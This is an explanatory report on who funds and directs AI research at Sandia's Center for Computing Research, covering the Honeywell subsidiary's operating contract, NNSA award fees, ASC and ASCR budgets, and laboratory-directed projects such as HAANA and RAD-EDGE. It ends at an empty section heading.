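# Who Funds and Directs AI Research at Sandia's Center for Computing Research

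## The center, its laboratory and the company that runs it

Sandia National Laboratories is one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, with main sites in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns it and oversees it through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that runs the weapons program. The other two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives. According to NNSA (2022), Sandia does the non-nuclear engineering for every US nuclear weapon and fits the weapons to their delivery vehicles. Its staff also work on treaty verification, cybersecurity, materials science and high-performance computing.

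The Center for Computing Research (CCR) is Sandia's main group for computer science, applied mathematics and computational science. Its researchers write algorithms and software for simulating physical systems on very large computers. They also study machine learning and unusual hardware such as neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. CCR is part of Sandia's research division, and its director reports through an associate laboratories director to the head of Sandia. It is not a legal entity, and Congress does not approve a separate budget for it.

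The head of the laboratory answers to the board of the company that runs Sandia. The head also answers to the federal government, first to NNSA's Sandia Field Office in Albuquerque, then to NNSA headquarters and the secretary of energy. Congress has power over both lines of authority because it appropriates the money.

Sandia is big. Gibson (2026), the laboratory's chief operating officer, gave New Mexico legislators a fiscal 2026 budget of $5.3 billion and a headcount of 16,320, of whom 12,915 work in New Mexico and 1,744 in California. (A federal fiscal year runs from October through September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

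More than half of that budget, 55.3 percent or about $2.9 billion, is NNSA weapons work. The next largest share, 21.4 percent, comes from outside DOE, most likely from the Defense Department's non-nuclear programs. A contract record, NNSA's *Modification 0286* (2026), supports this reading. It puts DOE and NNSA funding at Sandia at $3.46 billion for fiscal 2025, about two-thirds of what the laboratory spent that year. DOE's shares of the 2026 budget add up to roughly two-thirds only if they include the 55.3 percent and exclude the 21.4 percent. The four remaining categories each supply between 3.5 and 7.3 percent. One of them is all of DOE outside NNSA, including the Office of Science, a major funder of open computing research. That category therefore brings Sandia less than $390 million a year, and CCR competes for only part of it.

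### Owner, sponsor and operator

CCR's owner, sponsors and operator can each be said to run it. The *owner* is the federal government, with DOE, acting through NNSA, holding the sites and equipment. A *sponsor* pays for a particular piece of work and specifies what it wants. The *operator* is the company that employs the people and manages the sites from day to day. Since May 2017 that company has been National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell International.

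NNSA acts for the laboratory's owner and is also the largest sponsor, which is one reason people confuse the two roles. The Air Force is only a sponsor, so it can buy research from Sandia but has no say in who manages the laboratory.

A private company runs the government-owned laboratory for a fee under a management and operating contract. This type of contract dates from the Manhattan Project, when the Army needed to hire scientists quickly and keep them. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the government sets the program objectives, and the contractor supplies the work and private-sector management practices.

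Under NNSA's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2018), CCR mathematicians are employees of NTESS, not of the government. The government reimburses the costs of running the laboratory, including salaries, if they are reasonable and meet the contract's rules. It does not pay for snacks or, generally, for Honeywell's head-office expenses. Reimbursement depends on Congress appropriating the money. Honeywell guarantees NTESS's performance.

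The government keeps a great deal of control. NNSA decides how closely to supervise, and NTESS must give its overseers complete access to facilities, information and staff. A federal official called the contracting officer is the only person who can change the contract on the government's behalf, and can:

- order NTESS to stop any part of the work for 90 days, and then cancel the order or terminate that work;
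- take work away from NTESS and give it to another contractor or to federal employees;
- rewrite certain clauses without NTESS's consent when law, regulation or policy changes.

NTESS must also submit its overhead rates to the contracting officer every August and brief NNSA on what the overhead pays for. These rates matter to CCR because overhead charges finance the research fund that the laboratory itself allots.

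### How NTESS earns its fee

NTESS makes its money from fees paid on top of reimbursed costs. For DOE and NNSA work, the government pays a fixed fee in monthly installments regardless of performance, and once a year it unilaterally decides how much of a separate award fee NTESS has earned. NTESS cannot carry unearned award fee into a later year, and NNSA headquarters decides where in the weapons complex to spend that money. Honeywell's partners on the contract generally have to take their share from the same fee pool.

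Work for agencies outside DOE carries only a fixed fee, which may not exceed 0.9 percent of the estimated cost. In fiscal 2018 the fee was $9.4 million on about $1.05 billion of work.

NNSA grades NTESS annually. It writes an evaluation plan with goals, attaches money to each goal, and reports after the year ends. The plan is part of the contract. NNSA's *Modification 0277* (2025) added the fiscal 2026 plan in November 2025, nearly two months into the year it covers. In the latest full grade, for fiscal 2025, NTESS received an overall rating of "Excellent" and 92 percent of the available award fee, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

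| Goal, fiscal 2025 | Award fee at risk | Share of pool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $4.27 million | 40% | about 91% |
| Global nuclear security | $1.07 million | 10% | 97% |
| Science and technology | $1.60 million | 15% | 98% |
| Operations ("mission enablement") | $1.07 million | 10% | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $1.07 million | 10% | 85% |
| Leadership | $1.60 million | 15% | 95% |

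(The weapons score follows from the other five and the overall 92 percent.)

The pool adds up to $10.7 million, of which NTESS earned about $9.8 million. The 2018 contract had scheduled only $6.8 million for the year, so NNSA has enlarged the award fee since then. The same schedule set the fixed fee for fiscal 2025 at $17.1 million, which may also have grown. If the fixed fee was still $17.1 million and NTESS received the full 0.9 percent on roughly $1.8 billion of work for others, its fees total about $43 million, less than 1 percent of what Sandia spent.

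CCR's kind of work falls mainly under the science and technology goal. The achievements NNSA credited under that goal include a large neuromorphic computer, built on SpiNNaker2 chips, that Sandia deployed with a startup. NNSA said it was 18 times as efficient as graphics processors on complex simulations. If NTESS had scored 85 percent for science instead of 98, it would have lost about $208,000, which is too little to influence how a $5 billion laboratory is run. If the grades influence NTESS, it is because NNSA looks at past performance when it decides whether to keep a contractor.

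NNSA's performance ratings are weak evidence of how well a contractor performs, because almost all contractors score well. NTESS earned 89 percent in NNSA's *FY2022 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2023) and 91 percent in NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Performance Evaluation Summary*. For fiscal 2025, the Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists five of NNSA's contractors at about 92 percent, with Livermore at 91 and Los Alamos at 89. The visible exception was Savannah River, a production site in South Carolina, where NNSA criticized the contractor over a major plutonium project but still rated it "Very Good".

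### From AT&T to Honeywell

AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee. Martin Marietta then won the contract and merged into Lockheed Martin two years later. The company ran the laboratory through a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, for more than two decades.

Opening a contract like Lockheed's to competition can be hard. NNSA announced around 2012 that it would do so, but in March 2014 it reversed itself and gave Lockheed two more years, with an option for a third (Associated Press, 2014). An agency official told the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, that the secretary of energy wanted to wait for several studies of how NNSA and the laboratories were governed. The new terms favored Lockheed. According to *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee* (Jacobson, 2014), the company's guaranteed fee rose by $6.7 million, to $25 million a year, while the amount that depended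 on performance shrank.

In 2015 Sandia Corporation paid $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for an extension of its contract without competitive bidding. The present contract bars NTESS from spending federal funds to influence Congress on legislation or appropriations.

NNSA held a competition in 2016, and Lockheed lost. The agency chose NTESS, supported by Northrop Grumman and the Universities Research Association, on December 16. According to the award notice, which the Universities Research Association published, the contract was worth $2.6 billion a year over ten years if NNSA used every option. Sandia now spends about twice that each year. NTESS took over on May 1, 2017, after a transition of a little over three months.

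The contract had a five-year base term and five one-year options. In April 2022 NNSA exercised all five at once, which guaranteed NTESS the contract until April 30, 2027. The agency cited price, past performance and, above all, an immediate need for continuity. Leone (2022), in *NNSA makes early call to lock in Honeywell subsidiary to manage Sandia*, asked why exercising the options one year at a time would have been disruptive, but a spokesperson declined to explain. By committing early, NNSA gave up an annual chance to let the contract lapse, which is a more serious threat to a contractor than losing a few hundred thousand dollars of award fee.

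### What happens after April 2027

The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list dated July 7, 2026, shows the Sandia contract ending on April 30, 2027, with no options left to extend it. The list can be out of date, though. It shows the Livermore contract ending in September 2026, while NNSA's own table shows an extension to 2031.

In the longer term, NNSA plans to stagger the end dates of its contracts, since six of the eight were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. It now wants to compete one contract every other year, and its tentative schedule places Sandia's in fiscal 2036. NNSA has said it will first analyze whether competing the contract would bring "meaningful improvement in cost or performance", and any extension needs the secretary of energy's approval.

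If the 2036 date holds, NTESS would stay for roughly nine years after its present contract ends. The 2016 competition was for a term of at most ten years and four months, including the transition, so the extension would be almost as long as a second full contract and would be awarded without competitive bidding.

NNSA argues for spacing out the competitions mainly because of staffing. Few executives can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and bidders in simultaneous competitions have to compete for the same ones. Each competition also occupies federal procurement staff and senior officials while NNSA is modernizing seven weapons systems at once. A competition can take years. NNSA issued a draft solicitation for Savannah River in September 2024, and in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), it was still evaluating proposals and had to extend the existing contractor's contract through September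 2027.

The case for putting the Sandia contract up for competition sooner rests partly on price, and fees did fall after the 2016 competition. Lockheed had a guaranteed $25 million a year, while NTESS could earn at most $21 million in fixed and award fees for DOE work in fiscal 2019. The transition cost was set at $15.5 million in the contract, so the lower fees covered it in about four years. The saving is very small beside the laboratory's budget. A stronger argument would have to rest on performance, but the grades are too close together to show whether another company would do better. Competition does show an incumbent that it can lose the contract, and Lockheed's conduct suggests that incumbents take that possibility seriously.

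For 2027, timing may matter more than either argument. In the last competition, bidders submitted their bids by July 2016 and the winner took over in May 2017. Following the same schedule would have required bids by mid-2026. As of December 2026, less than five months remain, so at least a short extension for NTESS looks much more likely than a new operator on May 1.

The company behind Sandia could also change through a corporate split. Honeywell announced in February 2025 that it would split off its aerospace business. In 2018, a vice president in that business chaired the NTESS board and answered to NNSA for Sandia. Gibson's presentation of September 9, 2026 still lists Honeywell International as the parent. Replacing the parent requires the contracting officer's written approval in advance.

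### Could Honeywell redirect CCR's AI research?

Honeywell, which sells automation systems, could not simply tell CCR's machine-learning researchers to work on problems useful to its own products. Sponsors, including NNSA's simulation program and the Office of Science's computing program, pay for most of the researchers' time, and each sponsor's money is for that sponsor's work. Under the contract, NTESS's sole purpose is to manage Sandia. Honeywell and its affiliates must also follow a conflict-of-interest plan that NNSA approves, and NNSA staff can enter the laboratory and observe the work.

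Honeywell's main influence over the laboratory is that its subsidiary, NTESS, picks the people who run it, though not freely. The contract names the top managers, and NNSA's *Modification 0281* (2025) shows that their successors need approval. If NTESS removes a top manager within two years of appointment without the government's consent, it can lose reimbursement for two years of that person's pay.

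These managers have some choice in how they allot the laboratory's discretionary research money and what they put into overhead. In its fiscal 2025 report, NNSA praised NTESS for balancing "strategic investments in artificial intelligence" and facilities while spending less on overhead than planned. Company-appointed managers can therefore speed up or slow down AI work at Sandia, within limits that NNSA reviews every year. If Honeywell, the parent company, cared a great deal about AI, it could favor managers who did too, but this would influence the center slowly and would not give Honeywell ownership of the research agenda.

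Much at CCR would stay the same under a new operator. The computers and buildings would remain federal property, and sponsors could keep funding the same projects. NTESS's subcontracts, university agreements and arrangements with outside sponsors must be transferable to a successor, as must any data held in Honeywell's corporate systems. In 2017, NTESS inherited Lockheed's agreements, and existing management procedures stayed in force until NTESS replaced them.

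CCR's researchers would have a new employer, and perhaps different benefits and internal rules. The present contract gives Sandia's scientists the right to publish and to take part in open debate, subject to classification and other legal limits. They would keep that right only if the new contract also granted it. The larger change would be the new senior managers, who would control the discretionary research budget and so have the main say within the laboratory over which AI ideas get money before a sponsor asks for them.

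## Program money from NNSA and the Office of Science

Program money is money Congress appropriates for a specific federal program, whose office then sends it to a laboratory to do the program's work. CCR's two main sources are DOE programs: Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), in NNSA, which pays for simulating nuclear weapons, and Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), in the Office of Science, which pays for open research in mathematics and computing. Both fund AI at Sandia, but for different reasons and on very different scales.

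### From a budget request to a CCR project

NNSA and the Office of Science draft budget requests for their programs, the White House revises them, and the president sends them to Congress. The requests already include some deliverables. For fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* commits ASC to evaluating "data-flow" hardware on Vanguard-II, a prototype computer at Sandia. Data-flow hardware organizes a calculation around the movement of data.

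Congress sets policy and approves spending levels for NNSA in an annual defense authorization act, but provides the money through the Energy and Water Development appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The same appropriations act funds the Office of Science, so ASC and ASCR usually wait for the same bill.

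Congress mostly decides how much money a program gets, although committees can add instructions in the statements they publish with their bills. It gives Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) a lot of discretion. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the whole program as a single line, about $1.1 billion, in its table of what Congress controls. The Office of Science decides how to divide that money among laboratories, universities and topics.

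The program offices set most of the deliverables, each in its own way. ASC's federal managers and the three weapons laboratories agree on a yearly plan with milestones that each laboratory has to meet. ASCR generally invites proposals, sends them to outside scientists for review and chooses which to fund. An ASCR researcher therefore writes the first draft of the deliverables, while an ASC researcher usually starts from something the weapons program needs.

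In the last step, managers inside Sandia turn the plan into work for particular teams, some of them in CCR. *Overview of Sandia and ASC Program* (Collis, 2020) describes a program executive, a program manager and separate managers for ASC's subprograms. By then, researchers have little say over the purpose of the work, though they can still argue about the method.

In August 2020 Scott Collis directed both computing research at Sandia and the laboratory's ASC program, so he answered for ASC's deliverables and also managed many of the people who might produce them. That must have made it easier to staff ASC projects, but it also gave him, as head of the center, a strong reason to keep its largest computing sponsor happy. It is unclear whether one person still holds both jobs in 2026.

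### Congress has not settled the 2027 budget

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but as of December 7 Congress had not enacted full-year funding for either program. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith 2026) reported that the House cleared it on September 1. *BGOV Budget* (Cohen 2026) reported that negotiators ended the first weekend of December without a deal.

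The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA $27.07 billion, 17 percent less than the president requested but more than the $25.4 billion in regular funding for 2026. We can't tell from the total what would happen to ASC, since the committee could take the difference from construction or weapons production. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its Energy and Water bill on November 12.

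Under a stopgap funding bill, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programs. The 2027 figures below are requests, so Sandia may not get the increases in them.

### ASC: simulation in place of test explosions

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. The laboratories then needed another way to judge whether aging or modified weapons would work, so the government created ASC's forerunner in the mid-1990s to develop the necessary simulations. ASC now pays for the weapons codes, the physical models inside them, the computers they run on and checks of the results. The laboratories use these tools to assess the stockpile each year and to redesign or replace parts.

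Sandia's share of this work reflects that it is responsible for non-nuclear components. Its Sierra codes simulate structures, heat and fluid flow, and its RAMSES codes simulate how electrical systems respond to radiation and electromagnetic fields. Engineers can use these codes to estimate whether a component will survive a fire or the vibration of flight.

ASC has seven subprograms:

| Subprogram | What it pays for | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
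|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Codes | Full simulations of weapons | $181.9 million | $184.8 million |
| Physics and Engineering Models | Models of materials and processes, with their data | $109.5 million | $110.8 million |
| Verification and Validation | Evidence that the simulations are right | $74.5 million | $75.1 million |
| Computational Systems and Software Environment | Computers, system software and future technologies | $258.6 million | $263.7 million |
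| Facility Operations and User Support | Power, buildings, networks and help for users | $221.5 million | $222.4 million |
| Capabilities for Nuclear Intelligence | Tools for assessing foreign weapons | $20.0 million | $23.0 million |
| Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security | AI for design, manufacturing, certification and materials | none | $30.0 million |

Machine learning entered ASC as an aid to simulation, well before it had its own subprogram. Collis's slides include a list of ideas from about 2017 for using trained models to approximate turbulence too fine for a simulation to resolve, find signs of fracture or failure in large sets of results, and manage the computers. The list also included the possibility that machine learning would be a challenge for uncertainty quantification, which estimates how wrong a prediction might be.

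The new AI subprogram accounts for more than two-thirds of the $43.8 million increase that NNSA wants for ASC in 2027. It had no regular appropriation in 2026, though a separate 2025 law gave ASC $115 million for AI. NNSA projects that the subprogram will need about $81 million in 2028.

According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), Sandia's ASC funding dropped from $251.7 million in 2025 to $213.5 million in 2026, a cut of 15 percent, while ASC funding nationwide grew by 2 percent. The tables do not include a reason for the cut.

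My best guess is that the money went to supercomputers, if the equipment budget is a fair guide. NNSA's planned spending on the flagship machines at Los Alamos and Livermore rose by about $33 million between those years, while ASC's total rose by only $16 million, so the rest of ASC's budget had to shrink. Sandia's own budget for standard computing clusters stayed at $10 million. For 2027, NNSA wants to spend less on the flagship machines and raise Sandia's ASC funding to $240.7 million.

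### ASCR: open research with no weapons deliverable

ASCR supports applied mathematics, computer science and the large computers that DOE opens to outside scientists. It does not ask CCR researchers to help certify weapons. A successful project might produce a faster algorithm, a better way to program a new kind of chip, or a proof that a numerical method works. Researchers normally publish the results, and people outside Sandia can use them.

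Sandia receives a small share of ASCR funding. The Department of Energy's *Funding by Site Detail* lists $15.5 million for Sandia in 2026, compared with $285.8 million for Lawrence Berkeley, $281.9 million for Oak Ridge and $248.8 million for Argonne. Those three laboratories receive 73 percent of the program's funding, largely because they run its big computing facilities and its network. Sandia still received much more than the other two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, which got a little over $3 million each. The 2027 request would roughly triple their funding.

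The $15.5 million is probably an estimate. DOE lists $15,495,000 for Sandia in both 2025 and 2026, and its figures for Livermore, Los Alamos and Brookhaven also repeat to the nearest thousand dollars. DOE appears to have carried the numbers forward. The 2026 budget also had $120 million of ASCR money not assigned to any site, and some of it could have gone to Sandia later.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
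|---|---|---|---|
| ASC, national | $850.0 million | $866.0 million | $909.8 million |
| ASC, Sandia | $251.7 million | $213.5 million | $240.7 million |
| Sandia's share of ASC | 29.6% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| ASCR, national | $1,036.2 million | $1,116.3 million | $1,104.4 million |
| ASCR, Sandia | $15.5 million | $15.5 million | $19.3 million |
| Sandia's share of ASCR | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Sandia gets about 14 times as much from ASC as from ASCR, even though ASCR is the larger program nationally. The gap must be smaller inside CCR, because much of Sandia's ASC money pays for weapons codes and computer operations, and the ASC team comes from several centers. ASCR funds the kind of research that CCR specializes in.

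The 2027 request would raise Sandia's funding for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) by 24 percent but cut its total Office of Science funding by 29 percent. Most of the cut would fall on biological and environmental research, whose funding would drop from $16.9 million to $3.2 million.

### What each sponsor wanted from AI

In 2021, ASC had a machine-learning initiative at Sandia that dealt with the credibility of trained models. ASC checks its ordinary codes through *verification*, which tests whether a code solves its equations accurately, and *validation*, which tests whether the answers match the real world. A neural network trained to imitate a simulation is hard to check this way because it has no physical equations of its own to verify. It may also do well on cases similar to its training data and fail badly on others.

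Such failures matter a lot for weapons because engineers care about extreme conditions for which they have few measurements, and nobody can set off a warhead to check the network's prediction. A fast model is of limited use to ASC unless engineers know when to trust it, so the sponsor wanted evidence about a model's limits as well as its accuracy.

ASC has since moved closer to using AI in weapons decisions. NNSA's 2027 plans include AI tools to analyze data, such as CT scans of pits (the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons), used to certify vital components. NNSA also expects to move several AI pilot projects into early production use. These plans make the credibility problem more pressing, but they are not evidence that the 2021 initiative solved it.

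ASCR was interested in the hardware. In 2019 it committed $5.5 million over three years to a center that Sandia ran with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The center worked on *co-design*, developing chips, software and algorithms together. Companies design commercial AI chips mainly for commercial AI, but scientific problems often involve *sparse* data, in which most entries are zero, and multiplying those zeros wastes time and energy.

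One result was Union, a software framework that researchers from the three institutions and their industry colleagues published in 2021. Designers can use it to compare ways of dividing a calculation across an AI chip, estimating how much time and energy each would take before building the hardware. Other researchers can use the framework for their own chips, which is the kind of result ASCR looks for.

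The center cost about $1.8 million a year. If the partners split that evenly, Sandia got around $600,000, or 4 percent of its usual ASCR funding. NNSA's 2027 request for ASC's AI subprogram is 16 times the center's annual budget. ASCR can pay CCR's researchers to work on questions with no immediate use for weapons, but it cannot fund AI on the scale that ASC can.

### Work for other agencies

Sandia's sponsors outside DOE include the military services, intelligence agencies and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. These sponsors have the same kind of control over their projects as ASC has over its own.

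DARPA, for example, supported research at Sandia on scramjets, engines that burn fuel in a supersonic stream of air. Simulating one in detail takes so much computing time that engineers can do only a few runs. CCR specialists in uncertainty, including Michael Eldred and Gianluca Geraci, worked with other Sandia researchers on combining those runs with many faster, less accurate ones to estimate how far off the predictions could be. DARPA was interested in designing complicated machines with less guesswork. The methods are general, and engineers who simulate weapons are also short of computing time.

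An agency can also benefit from work it does not sponsor. ASC's nuclear intelligence subprogram adapts weapons tools to help intelligence agencies assess foreign weapons, but NNSA funds this work, so the money should be counted under ASC.

### When both programs use the same thing

The two programs are harder to separate in software than in a budget table. Kokkos, which began at Sandia, lets programmers write code once and run it efficiently on chips from different manufacturers. Collis lists it among the tools of ASC, which would otherwise need years to rewrite the weapons codes for every new supercomputer. Kokkos also received support from the Exascale Computing Project, a joint effort by the Office of Science and NNSA to prepare for a new generation of supercomputers.

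Each piece of work on Kokkos can be classified by the program that funds it, but labeling Kokkos itself as weapons software or open-science software would be pointless. If ASC pays someone to make Kokkos run a weapons code on its next computer, that is ASC work, and ASC decides whether the job is finished. If ASCR pays for research into a new programming method, that remains ASCR work even when a weapons code later uses the result. Because Kokkos is open source, each program benefits from work the other has funded.

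ASC also funds open research at universities, so secrecy does not separate the programs either. The 2020 slides assign Sandia staff to help and review projects at nine universities, with reviewers judging progress on milestones and deliverables. ASC can therefore manage open research more closely than a typical research grant would.

A neuromorphic computer is a harder case because someone has to buy it. ASC's plans for future technologies include neuromorphic computing, so NNSA has a reason to pay for a machine like the SpiNNaker2 system at Sandia. If an ASCR-funded mathematician wanted to run an algorithm on the same machine, the program that bought it would control access, while ASCR would still decide what the mathematician had to deliver.

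Several sponsors can also share the cost of a supercomputer. At Livermore, ASC, NNSA's nonproliferation research program and a laboratory overhead fund are jointly paying for Tuolumne, an unclassified machine. The computer a CCR project used is therefore not enough to identify the project's sponsor.

### CCR's budget is not public

DOE publishes its funding by site and by program, so its tables have no line for CCR. Sandia's ASC and ASCR funding totals $229 million for 2026, but that is not CCR's budget.

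The sum includes too much, because other centers do much of the ASC work and some of the money goes to computers and their upkeep. It also leaves out the laboratory's own research fund and sponsors outside DOE.

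## Research money the laboratory allots itself

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is research that a national laboratory chooses for itself and pays for by adding a charge to its other work. Sandia spent $265.4 million on it in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). That is more than Sandia received that year from ASC and about 17 times what it received from ASCR. CCR competes for the money with all the laboratory's other research, from batteries to hypersonic flight.

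The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) defines LDRD as "creative and innovative" research that a laboratory's director selects to keep the laboratory strong in defense-related science. By contrast, an office in Washington decides the purpose of work paid for with program money, and an outside funder judges grant proposals, even when the idea comes from a researcher.

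Sponsors pay for LDRD as part of the overhead rate, but unlike ordinary overhead, it funds particular research projects rather than the shared costs of running the laboratory. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on use of funds for laboratory directed research and development purposes* (2025) bars the weapons laboratories from spending LDRD money on general administration.

### How the charge works

Sandia funds Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) by adding the same percentage to the cost of nearly all its work, whoever the sponsor is. The percentage applies to operating costs and equipment but not to large construction projects or LDRD itself. In 2025 the rate was 5.48 percent on a base of $4.84 billion.

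Suppose NNSA sends Sandia $10 million for a simulation project, and the LDRD charge, 5.48% of the cost of the work, has to come out of that sum. About $9.48 million then pays for the work, and about $520,000 goes to LDRD. At the same rate, Sandia's 2026 ASC funding would provide LDRD with about $11 million, and its ASCR funding about $800,000.

Multiplying each sponsor's part of the 2025 base by the rate gives a rough idea of who pays:

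| Sponsor | Work in the 2025 base | Implied LDRD charge |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | $3,045 million | $166.9 million |
| Defense Department | $1,293 million | $70.9 million |
| DOE's Office of Science | $85 million | $4.7 million |
| Rest of DOE | $308 million | $16.9 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $60 million | $3.3 million |
| Other outside sponsors | $52 million | $2.8 million |

By law, DOE must let each of the three weapons laboratories use between 5 and 7 percent of its national security funding for LDRD. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*, sets a limit of 6 percent on money from the annual energy and water bill. NNSA gets its money from that bill, so 6 percent is probably the effective maximum. Livermore came close to it in 2025, at 5.92 percent.

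On the same base, Sandia would have raised $242 million at 5 percent and $291 million at 6 percent, so the choice of rate can change the amount raised by up to $48 million a year.

Congress has changed the maximum several times. It was 6 percent in the 1991 defense act, 4 percent in fiscal 2000, 6 percent again in 2001, 8 percent in 2006 and 6 percent in 2014. Congress added the 5 percent minimum in the 2016 defense act.

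### Who picks the projects

Sandia's leaders divide the LDRD program into investment areas and set priorities for each. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes seven areas based on scientific disciplines and others that follow the laboratory's five national security portfolios. A third group, made up of larger initiatives, comes under the chief research officer.

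Researchers propose projects, and reviewers inside the laboratory choose among them. The Department of Energy's current rules, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), allow review by scientific peers, technical managers or both. They also call for "a significant number" of projects to come from individual researchers or small teams. Projects should normally be fairly small and last no more than 36 months.

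Sandia funded 536 projects through this program in 2025, of which 260 were new. The median project size was $445,000, probably per year, since the program's total cost, excluding management, averages $486,000 per project. Sandia calls its investments in AI "substantial and growing", but its summary figures do not list separate amounts for AI or computing.

NNSA has less say over individual projects under the 2026 rules. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 413.2B* (2006) required a federal site office to review every project each year and agree to it before work could start or continue. DOE's report on fiscal 2025 still described project-by-project approval. The new order, approved on August 5, 2026, drops that requirement. NNSA's field office now authorizes the program as a whole and, at least every five years, approves Sandia's plan for choosing projects.

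The change applies to Sandia only once the contracting officer has put the new order into NTESS's contract. Until then, NTESS must follow the version already in the contract.

### Grand Challenges

A Grand Challenge is an LDRD project for a problem that needs a large team from several fields. These projects belong to the chief research officer's group of initiatives, so senior managers probably have more influence over them than over an ordinary proposal. Sandia's overview of the program does not give a standard budget or length for them, though DOE's normal limit of 36 months suggests that they last about three years.

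DOE generally forbids LDRD projects that would need other funds to reach their technical goals. When a project ends, the team files a report with DOE. Sandia also wants sponsors to pay for further development, which is the usual way for an LDRD idea to become part of a weapon, satellite or computer code.

#### HAANA: learning from the brain

Hardware Acceleration of Adaptive Neural Algorithms (HAANA) was a Grand Challenge that brought together Sandia's computing, materials and cybersecurity centers. In early project slides titled *Hardware Acceleration of Adaptive Neural Algorithms (HAANA)*, James and Dixon (2015) divided the work into algorithms, computer architecture and hardware for learning. CCR's publication list includes James, Aimone and colleagues' talk on the project, which has the same title. The final report, *Hardware Acceleration of Adaptive Neural Algorithms* (James, Dixon and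 colleagues, November 2017), has 67 authors.

HAANA's researchers wanted to detect threats in images and computer traffic. Machine learning was already good at finding patterns, but it needed a lot of training data and often got worse when real-world data changed. The researchers thought ideas from neuroscience could help. One of their methods, neurogenic deep learning, adds processing nodes to a trained network so that it can recognize new features.

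They also built hardware for the multiplication that takes up much of a neural network's computing time. Their design was a crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance, *G*, stores one of the network's weights. When the inputs arrive as voltages, *V*, the current on output wire *j* is

*I*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G*<sub>ij</sub>*V*<sub>i</sub>

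The grid therefore does all the multiplications and additions at once, where it stores the weights. An ordinary processor must use energy to fetch the weights from memory.

Real resistors are harder to program than ideal ones. The team made 10-by-10 arrays from tantalum oxide and found that the effect of a programming pulse depended on the resistor's starting conductance. Random noise made the weights still harder to set. The researchers built a simulator to estimate how such flaws would affect a network's accuracy, which let them compare devices without building a whole computer from each one.

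James and colleagues also reported better speech classification from a design that processes signals as timed spikes. Their executive summary does not include a budget or name a sponsor that took over the work. HAANA began when Lockheed ran Sandia and finished after NTESS took over.

#### RAD-EDGE: AI for satellites

At least one of HAANA's ideas, analog circuits that compute inside memory, reappeared in a later Grand Challenge, Radiation-Hardened Edge Processing (RAD-EDGE). Its leader, Sapan Agarwal, had been a member of the HAANA team. RAD-EDGE was meant for satellites and aircraft, where power is scarce and radiation can disrupt electronics. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-Inspired Machine Learning* gives the project's goal as 100 times more computing per watt than the best existing technology could manage under those conditions.

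RAD-EDGE produced radiation-resistant memory devices, along with tools for estimating how a new device would affect a complete application. It also led to 32 papers and supported seven postdoctoral researchers and 29 interns. Sandia says the work shows that analog computing can outperform conventional digital systems, but its summary includes no measured result to compare with the hundredfold goal.

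The project brought in more than $20 million of later funding, including some from the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons program to develop prototypes ready for space. This is good evidence that somebody outside the LDRD program wanted the technology. Sandia's summary does not give the Grand Challenge's cost, so its value for money is harder to judge. The summary also does not name the centers that took part, so CCR's role is unclear.

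### Projects on trustworthy AI

Sandia says trusted AI sets its AI research apart. Laura Matzen led one LDRD project to test whether people trust an algorithm for good reasons. Participants analyzed seismic data with an algorithm's help, while the researchers varied how much of its workings participants could see and whether they could adjust it.

People's trust in the algorithm often had little to do with whether it improved their performance. When participants could change its settings, they often made it agree with their mistaken assumptions about the data, then trusted it highly because it agreed with them. Giving users more control is a common suggestion for making AI safer, but it can backfire, as it did in this experiment.

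Another team, led by Jaideep Ray, used generative AI to turn photographs and other loose evidence into numbers with error estimates. As a test, the team estimated the size of the 2020 explosion in Beirut. They used a model that interprets images to assess the damage to buildings, then converted the assessments into blast pressures. They combined these with evidence such as seismograph readings and the size of the crater, and estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons of TNT. Ground-level photographs were more reliable than satellite-style radar images.

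LDRD also pays for assurance work that is not specifically about AI. John Bender's project developed ways to show that properties proved for separate digital components still hold when engineers combine the components. On one system, an analysis that had run out of memory after eight hours finished in a minute. Sandia is moving the tools into ASC's software, so in this case research the laboratory chose feeds directly into the weapons simulation program.

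### How independent is the money?

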